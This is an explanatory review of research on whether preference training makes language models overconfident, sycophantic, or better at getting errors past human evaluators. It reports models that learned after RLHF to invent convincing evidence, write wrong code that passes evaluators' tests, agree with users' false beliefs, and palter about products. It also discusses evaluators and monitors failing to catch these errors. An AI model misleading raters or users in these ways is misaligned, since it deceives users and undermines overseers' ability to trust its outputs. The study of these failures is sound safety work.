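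A separate group of crowdworkers scored responses for overall quality, which is closer to what raters do in preference training. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A rater with these priorities would teach a model to answer when it should abstain. However, there is rarely a good reason to refuse to write a product description, so people might be more forgiving of "I don't know" as an answer to an obscure factual question.

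Quality scores also correlated with assertiveness, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that causation could run either way, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score. They call this evidence preliminary, and it can't be stronger than that because the models differed in too many other ways.

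### The price of expressing doubt

An assertive tone could win approval because people like confidence or because they dislike doubt. An experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate the two. Researchers showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an assistant's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and also when it began with a plain statement such as "The answer is...". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

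So a model gains little trust by claiming to be certain, but loses a lot by admitting doubt. This fits how nine models from 2023 behaved when Zhou and colleagues gave them exam questions. Without special instructions, only about 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt.

Someone might prefer a hedged answer but still look it up instead of relying on it, so reliance isn't a direct measure of preference. Zhou and colleagues therefore also examined the datasets that developers use for preference training, and concluded that human annotators are biased against expressions of uncertainty. It is hard to tell why from such data, because hedged answers may also be vaguer or less complete. To isolate the effect of hedging, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change only how confidently it is worded.

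In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to stated confidence by adding a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a low score (0 to 3) to an identical copy. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether or not people had originally preferred that response. When the researchers gave the worse of two different responses a high score and the better one a low score, the reward models chose the worse response much more often.

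This experiment involved no human raters. Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models can't have copied a preference for high scores directly from the people who rated their training data. They may instead have learned a general preference for confident language and extended it to numerical scores, which those raters had hardly seen.

### Newer reward models

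Reward models still had this bias in 2026. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, including the leader of a prominent public ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

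The next table shows this loss for each model, then two results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The last column comes from a separate test of agreement with the user.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one | Sides with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 9.4 points | 46.0% | 37.6% | 63.3% |
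| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 30.9% | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 55.6% | 6.1% | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 56.8% | 28.3% | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 46.3% | 2.4% | 30.8% |

A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged. Skywork-Llama-8B did so for only 2.4% of the wrong answers, so a language model trained against it would nearly always get a higher score for a wrong answer by deleting the hedge. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, had the weakest bias toward confident errors. One older model isn't enough to establish that the bias has grown, but these results show no sign that it has shrunk.

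The developers of the newer reward models had worked on a different bias, the preference for long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the correct answer to school maths problems 81.2% of the time, but only 56.2% after the researchers lengthened that answer. Developers can remove or even reverse a bias, so reward models don't just reproduce their raters' preferences.

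The bias against hedging also looks fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracted it. The average loss of accuracy disappeared, and the models' average score on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. A company that wanted its models to express doubt could presumably do the same.

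These results cover small open reward models and mostly short answers to exam-style questions. The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish their reward models, which may have very different biases. Fein and colleagues also didn't train any language models against the reward models they tested.

### Agreement with the user

An answer can also win approval by telling users what they already believe, which is called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people and reward models would choose a response that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One response agreed convincingly, and others corrected the user, with or without an explanation.

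The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored responses that agreed with a user's misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for detail, because the bare corrections gave none. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeable responses, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response still scored higher 45% of the time.

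Five crowdworkers judged each pair of responses, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They had no internet access and couldn't always tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth. The falsehoods were also unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 versions of each and used a reward model to pick the best.

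In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with the user, generated 4,096 responses to each misconception, and used Claude 2's reward model to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were still sycophantic. An ideal judge that always picked a truthful response when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic response even though a truthful one was available.

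Even so, choosing responses this way reduced sycophancy, though not by as much as it could have. Reinforcement learning also had mixed effects on Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so raters' approval can't be the only source.

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people chose, but no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

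*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) covers HH-RLHF again, along with two other datasets. A language model judged how much each response agreed with the user's claim and also whether that claim was valid. Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

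| Dataset | Who judged | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

Responses to the same prompt were often equally agreeable. When they differed, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was justified, since a response should agree with a user who is right. The clearest exception is in Chatbot Arena, where people favoured responses that endorsed a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim.

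This weakens the simple explanation that raters love flattery and models learn to supply it. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model could still learn the wrong thing from good raters. If most users in the data are right, agreeing with them usually means being correct, so the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself.

Something like this may have happened in the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time, counting only questions that they answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. This bias was harder to remove than the one against hedging, because corrections that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

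The same bias can arise without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model with an automatic judge that either emphasised each value or favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement was 39.9% when the judge emphasised the values and 36.9% when it favoured their opposites. The gap is small, especially as the researchers had chosen the 20 values most likely to produce one. Values picked at random shifted agreement in both directions.

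### GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training

If raters favor confident answers, training on their preferences should make models overconfident. The best-known result on this question is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. OpenAI then grouped the options by probability and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. For a perfectly calibrated model, options with a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time, and all the points lie on a diagonal line.

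The pretrained model came very close to that line, with a calibration error (the average gap between probability and accuracy) of 0.007. After post-training, the error was 0.074, about ten times as large. The hypothesis predicts a change in this direction, but OpenAI's plot can't show that raters caused it, because GPT-4's post-training combined demonstrations, human preferences and rewards from automatic classifiers, and the plot compares only the model before and after all three.

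*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one small open model. The pretrained version and the version trained only on demonstrations were better calibrated than the version also trained on preferences, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference training harmed calibration, but not necessarily because anyone's judgement was flawed.

Even a perfect judge can make a model's probabilities overconfident. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model accurately gives the first a 70% chance of being right. If it picks answers in those proportions, it will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always picks the first, it will be right 70% of the time. Always picking the first therefore earns more reward, so training pushes that answer's probability towards 100%, although it is still right only 70% of the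 time. Learning from demonstrations doesn't have this effect, because it rewards the model for matching how often each answer appears.

Leng and colleagues offer better evidence that the approval signal matters, because they changed the reward model and kept the training prompts the same. They adjusted a reward model to favour high stated confidence on good responses and low on bad ones. Language models trained with it were better calibrated than those trained with the original. Compared with standard preference training, their method reduced the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school maths problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73. The original reward model was therefore at least partly responsible for the overconfidence, though the study covered only two small models.

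In reasoning models, accuracy-only grading may also contribute, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) argues.

A model that is poorly calibrated after preference training may still keep track of what it knows. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further training aimed at calibration reduced a preference-trained Llama model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.024. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model to correct GPT-4o's confidence, which reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

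A comparison between model generations could easily hide the damage post-training does to calibration. Post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse on MMLU, but GPT-4 was still far better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

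### Errors that raters can see

Early results also showed large benefits from training on human feedback. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on demonstrations and raters' preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses to tasks such as summarising a given text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

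Demonstrations may account for some of this improvement, but we would also expect preference training to improve summaries. The rater has the source text and can reject a summary that includes details missing from it. When raters can check an answer this easily, the detection rate is high and their approval is a good guide to truth. A model learns to avoid the errors its raters notice, so the same training could reduce invented details in summaries while leaving obscure factual errors in place or making them sound more assured.

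More careful raters would extend this benefit to harder questions. In responses written without any instruction about tone, Hosking and colleagues found nearly five times as many factual errors as their crowdworkers did. The crowdworkers could also search the web, so tools alone can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest using a selected group of trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, or combining several people's judgements more carefully.

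The obstacle is the time needed to check answers. The postgraduates who checked HalluHard's judge took about an hour per answer. At that pace, checking both responses in the 15,000 pairs that Sharma and colleagues sampled would take about 30,000 hours.

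## Does training on raters' approval make errors harder to detect?

Training on approval can make errors harder to detect, at least when the training score doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones. The most direct evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators accepted far more wrong answers from two small models after reinforcement learning than before. Critics later found that the setup of one of the two tasks made this result much more likely than ordinary training would. The mechanism looks real, but the experiment is a poor guide to how large the effect is in leading chatbots.

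### The same wrong answers, before and after training

Wen and colleagues used a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, the model gets a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers and writes an argument for it. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test for the problem (34 tests on average).

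Both models had about 7 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate existing arguments or correct programs, then went through reinforcement learning. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions and one trained on Chatbot Arena users' votes. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The rule agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

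Then 35 evaluators hired online had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program. The online evaluators could see the passage, and the students could run the code. Everyone earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, while correctness barely changed. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

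| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Fall in errors needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 37% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 33% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 38% |

Detection could have fallen merely because the model had stopped making obvious errors, so Wen and colleagues counted only the questions it got wrong both before and after training. The reading task had only two possible answers, so on these questions the model gave the same wrong answer both times and only its argument differed. The programming comparison is less controlled because two wrong programs can fail in different ways.

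Each acceptance rate seems to be based on only about 100 questions, so the increases of 18 to 24 points have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The increases are too large to be chance, but their exact size is uncertain.

Laziness doesn't explain the increases either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones. A few gullible people can't be responsible, because between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the version of the experiment, made more mistakes after the training. With the task-specific reward model, 58.5% of all verdicts on reading answers were wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. (An evaluator who answered "not sure" counted as rejecting the answer, so some of these mistakes were hesitations over correct answers.)

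Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, and people judged 160 of the questions again. This time correctness rose, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. Reinforcement learning itself therefore can't account for most of the effect, and the flaws in the reward mattered.

### Invented statistics and unreadable programs

The reading model invented evidence both before and after reinforcement learning, but its later inventions were more believable. Asked what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals, the earlier version argued in general terms that publishers would save money. The later version produced a long quotation full of figures about the British and Australian economies, which led an evaluator to approve the wrong answer. The model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its answer, which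 could mislead even someone who checked them.

The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by supporting the other, which revealed the error.

After the training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. Wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first test. In one case, the later program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier one 58.3%, but the evaluator caught the errors in only the earlier program. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their tests instead. They had fewer of the edge-case mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

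Some of these changes would improve a correct answer, since people rightly prefer consistent arguments and programs that don't crash. But inconsistency and crashes had also helped evaluators notice errors, and the training removed these signs without correcting the errors.

Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity, but it did no better than the people. It was little better than guessing on the approval-trained programming model, although it worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a hidden trigger. We would expect this failure if the model doesn't represent its wrong answers as false, but a detector that is too weak would also fail.

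### How far must errors fall to compensate?

If people accept 65.1% of errors instead of 41.0%, the error rate has to fall by 37% (1 − 41.0/65.1) to keep the number of undetected errors constant. A model that used to err on 20% of questions would have to err on only 12.6% to keep undetected errors at 8.2% of answers.

Errors didn't fall in the experiment. With the general reward model, accuracy on the reading task was about 52% before training and 50% after. If the acceptance rates in the table hold for all the wrong answers, undetected errors rose from about 22% to about 35% of all answers.

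The fall in wrong answers exceeds the 37% threshold in some published trends but not in others. On AA-Omniscience, wrong answers fell by about a quarter from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and by more than half from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20. But the threshold comes from comparing a model before any training on approval with the same model afterwards. Successive chatbots have usually all had such training, so acceptance would rise from one to the next only if the later model exploited its raters more than the earlier one did. The threshold for a single generation could be much lower, or there may be none.

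### What the reward model couldn't see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment and found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. They therefore had almost no basis for identifying the right answer and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

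The model in training had hardly more information, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

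Readers of the original paper could easily have missed this. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model in training, which did receive part of the passage.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and asked the model to reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full passages but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, unlike in their rerun of the original setup, so the earlier fall depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

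The repair is good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to answer correctly when it has the information it needs. It is weaker evidence about whether errors become harder to detect, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations. They checked whether accuracy fell as reward rose, but a model can also exploit raters while its accuracy improves, if its remaining errors become more convincing.

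Even so, the gain in accuracy would probably have outweighed such an effect. Errors fell from 51% to 28% of answers, a relative drop of 45%, more than the 33% needed to keep undetected errors from increasing with this reward model. If acceptance of errors had risen as much as in the original experiment, undetected errors would still have fallen from about 24% to about 20% of answers.

Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with an online version of their critique. They call their system a "model organism", meaning one built to display a problem so that researchers can study it. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that popular training software often cuts long inputs short. They also point out that they never prompted the model to deceive people or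 rewarded it for doing so. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Wen and colleagues' paper presented its setup as standard practice and that later papers cite it as a natural example of the problem.

Wen and colleagues have a point about hurried raters, who often judge claims without seeing the source. But the evaluators in this study had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. The model in training usually couldn't work out the right answer, and a right answer earned little extra reward, so persuasive arguments were almost the only way to score higher. The reading result is best taken as showing what happens when training barely rewards correct answers.

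The criticism weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might favour dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this accounted for most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the experiment. The result's main limitation is that training used only two easy tests, with no reward model or human judgement. It shows that a model trained against a weak automatic check can fool people who would check in the same way. Developers who use badly written tests in verifiable-reward training could run into the same problem, even if no raters are involved.

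### From 7 billion parameters to leading chatbots

The effect should be smaller in leading models than in these small ones. Leading models can read whole documents and often answer correctly, which gives them a realistic way to earn approval. Much of their training also uses answer keys, and Wen and colleagues found that models misled people far less when they were rewarded for actual correctness.

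Other differences could make the effect larger. A more capable model can presumably argue better for a wrong answer. Ordinary raters may also be easier to fool than the people in this study. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task, tested them, and dropped the ten who did worst, in particular those who blindly agreed with the model. They say much crowdsourced feedback comes from untrained, anonymous users who might spend a minute on an answer.

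Developers also want leading models to handle problems that few raters can check in minutes. When the model can't solve such a problem and the rater can't check the answer, both are in much the same position as in the flawed reading task. A capable model might therefore exploit its raters very little on everyday questions but a great deal on the hardest ones.

### Claims that a shopper can't check

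The reading model often lacked the information it needed, so its errors reflected both ignorance and persuasion. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by controlling what the model knew. The paper takes the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without regard for their truth.

In their main test, an assistant helps a user choose between products in 1,200 shopping scenarios. The assistant sees a table of each product's features, but the user sees only the prices. The researchers varied the table's information on whether the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted. They compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The next table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

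| What the model was told about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Missing | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last row is the most important because the model had the correct information, so neither ignorance nor guessing can explain why it made a false claim two thirds of the time. The user couldn't see the feature table, so an evaluator who judges satisfaction on the spot has almost no chance of discovering that the feature is missing and will rate a false claim as highly as an equally pleasing true one. After RLHF, more than 80% of the responses received the top satisfaction rating.

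Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After RLHF, its claims depended much less on these estimates. Their measure of indifference to truth, which runs from 0 (claims follow beliefs closely) to 1 (claims are unrelated to beliefs), rose by 0.285. They conclude that the model was no longer committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

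When the table didn't specify the feature, the model said so 62.3% of the time before RLHF but only 9.7% afterwards. In Tülu 3, by contrast, abstention on unanswerable questions mostly rose during preference training. Preference training evidently has no fixed effect on abstention, and much depends on what raters want and can check.

The most harmful tactic is paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A benchmark that checks each statement against the facts would mark a paltering answer as correct, so the tactic would not appear in a hallucination rate. Liang and colleagues measured how much each tactic reduced the value users got from their decisions. The loss associated with paltering nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed at around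 0.55.

Labels such as paltering are rather subjective, however. A language model assigned them. It matched the majority of human judges in 70% to 90% of cases, but the judges agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. The results on product features don't have this weakness, because the researchers knew what the table contained.

The effect was also much smaller in other settings. Across 2,400 scenarios with many kinds of assistant, the four tactics that Liang and colleagues tracked became about 8 to 10 percentage points more common after RLHF, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shopping scenarios, where false claims are unusually rewarding and impossible to check. The shopping figures are therefore probably near the upper end of what such training does.

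### When wrong answers replace non-answers

Undetected errors can also become more common simply because a model makes more errors, even if those errors are no harder to detect. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern across several generations of models. The researchers tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open project by a group of scientists. The tasks were additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, wrong and avoidant, a category that includes abstentions and anything else that doesn't answer the question.

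Later models answered more questions correctly, but they also avoided fewer, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. Wrong answers replaced many of the avoidant responses. Among the questions that models didn't answer correctly, the share they answered wrongly rather than avoided rose sharply. Models didn't reliably avoid harder questions more often than easy ones.

The researchers also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether responses were correct. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as hard. They caught errors reliably only on easy additions and many anagrams, where checking takes little effort.

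The GPT series can't show what caused the change, because OpenAI altered the models' size, data and post-training along the way and added an output filter to the later ones. Three LLaMA models and six BLOOM models allow a better comparison, because Lexin Zhou and colleagues could test versions of each with the same pretraining, with and without post-training. The post-trained versions avoided answering much less often and made more errors, so post-training has this effect at a given size. Size also contributes, since larger models without post-training had a higher share of errors among the questions they didn't get right.

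However, not all post-training uses raters' approval. The six BLOOM models learned from examples of many tasks, without any human feedback, so approval can't explain their results. The three LLaMA models went through RLHF, but also supervised fine-tuning and safety training, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these stages.

The drop in avoidance also exaggerates the loss of caution. Models without post-training often produced text that wasn't an answer, which counted as avoidance, much like the base model that continues a quiz instead of answering it. A model that learns to answer questions will replace some of this text with wrong answers even if it is no less cautious. Explicit admissions of not knowing were more common among the avoidant responses of post-trained models, but not nearly enough to offset the overall decline in avoidance.

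The human part of the study compares acceptance across levels of difficulty, not before and after post-training, so it can't show whether post-training made errors more convincing. It does show that people's checks were too weak to compensate for the extra errors. Nobody mistakes a rambling non-answer for a correct answer, so when plausible errors replace non-answers, more errors go undetected even if the detection rate stays the same.

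The study left out reasoning models and models with tools. Lexin Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models still answering questions beyond their ability, but hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens. The newer models from Google and xAI abstain far more than their predecessors, which suggests that the trend wasn't permanent.

### Can people do better with more help?

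Giving evaluators more time and a search engine can backfire. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* limited evaluators to a few minutes, whereas participants in *Confirmation bias: a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) did online research before settling on a verdict. Afterwards, they were more confident in the system's answers, even when the answers were wrong. People who search for support for a claim often find something that looks like support. In two further experiments, evaluators knew that the model was usually but not always right, and simple procedures for checking its answers brought no overall advantage.

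Citations can create false confidence in a similar way. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, its formality and the number of sources it cited. They described checking as mentally overwhelming, which may have pushed them towards these shortcuts. Anyone who counts citations without opening them would be easily misled by the research answers in HalluHard, where many claims cite a real source that doesn't support them.

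Neither study compares the same model before and after preference training. Their results help explain why people miss errors but can't show that training made those errors harder to find.

Raters could have much less trouble detecting errors if models admitted their failures. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that such admissions are unstable in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters during reinforcement learning based on automatic checks rather than raters' approval. It distinguishes wrong answers in which the model admits failure from silent failures, which end without an admission, and false claims of success. Adding a method called failure-conditional anchoring to the training made no detectable difference to the smaller model's average rate of false success claims. In the larger model, it reduced both silent failures and false claims of success, but more of the false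 claims remained.

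## Which patterns of error would tell rater exploitation from other causes?

The clearest sign of rater exploitation would be errors that become harder to spot during preference training while the questions, the model's knowledge and the test stay the same. Wen and colleagues measured something close to this in two small models. Published results for larger models mostly lack the human judgements needed to check for this, and another explanation usually fits the error patterns at least as well as rater exploitation does.

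A hallucination rate can change because the model learned to exploit its raters, because accuracy-only grading taught it to guess, because it knows more or less than before, or because the test or the tools changed. These causes can act together, but the table shows the pattern of errors to expect from each one alone.

| Pattern | Rater exploitation | Accuracy-only grading | Limits of knowledge | Changes in test or tools |
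|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of training | Errors get harder to spot during preference training | Guessing increases during training against an answer key | Errors date from pretraining and change little | Scores change when the prompt or the scoring does |
| Cost of checking | At equal difficulty, more errors where raters can't check | The cost to a person makes no difference | Errors depend on how obscure the fact is | Search removes the errors it can settle |
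| Popularity and accuracy | Approval rises faster than accuracy | Accuracy can rise through guessing, without more approval | Both rise together | Rankings change with the voters and prompts |
| Prompts flagged by users | Errors fall more on flagged prompts than on others | No particular difference | Errors fall wherever the model has learned more | Errors can seem to fall between equally good models |

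### The stage at which errors change

Rater exploitation can begin only once raters' approval is part of the reward, which usually happens in preference training. Gaps in knowledge shouldn't change much after pretraining, because the later stages teach few new facts.

The Allen Institute for AI has published scores after each training stage for two families of open models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports them for three sizes of model, and *Olmo 3* for four models, two of which ("Think") write out their reasoning before answering. PopQA tests recall with short questions about famous and obscure subjects. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares replies with those of a reference model, and the win rate is corrected for length. Each cell gives the percentages after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after the final reinforcement learning.

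| Model | PopQA accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 |
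| Olmo 3 32B Think | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 |

Preference training left recall almost unchanged in two Tülu 3 models, lowered it by 2.3 points in the third, and raised it by about four to five points in every Olmo 3 model. Repeated runs of PopQA had a standard deviation of only about 0.16 points, so chance can't explain the larger changes. Preference training made Tülu 3 better at choosing true statements over common misconceptions, raising the 8B model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8% to 56.1% and the 70B model's from 55.7% to 67.9%.

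These results count against the idea that preference training generally makes models worse on facts. They don't show whether the remaining errors became more convincing. TruthfulQA was a multiple-choice test here, so models had no chance to write persuasively. PopQA accuracy also doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so Olmo 3 may have gained partly by attempting more questions. If the scorer only checks whether the right name appears somewhere in the reply, longer replies would also raise accuracy.

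In the final training stage, Olmo 3's accuracy on PopQA fell by 1 to 6.6 points. More guessing alone can't explain this, since a model that guesses more should get at least as many questions right. The models may have lost some recall or started to abstain more. When the developers extended this stage for the 32B Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps, its PopQA accuracy fell by another point, while its score on a mathematics competition rose from 72.5% to 78.1%. With search tools, the two Instruct models lost only about half a point on a subset of SimpleQA in the final stage, so tools may hide a loss of recall.

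However, the preferences for both families came from language models rather than people. Tülu 3 used a language model as the judge. Olmo 3 Think had no judge. Its developers paired a large model's answer with a much smaller model's and always treated the large model's answer as the better one. Because nobody compared the two answers, neither could have fooled a rater.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B more than doubled during preference training and stayed high afterwards. Training only on pairs that preferred a larger model's response to a smaller model's produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs judged by GPT. The larger model may agree with users more than the smaller one does, and training would then copy that difference. So sycophancy, which people commonly blame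 on raters, can arise without any fallible judgement, even at the stage where rater exploitation should begin.

### Confident errors in the same models

A model's confidence might reveal a change that its accuracy doesn't. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested each stage of Tülu 3 8B on 22,267 factual questions. It counted an answer as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. The last column is calculated from the other two.

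| Stage of Tülu 3 8B | Confident and right, of all questions | Confident and wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| Preference training | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Verifiable-reward training | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

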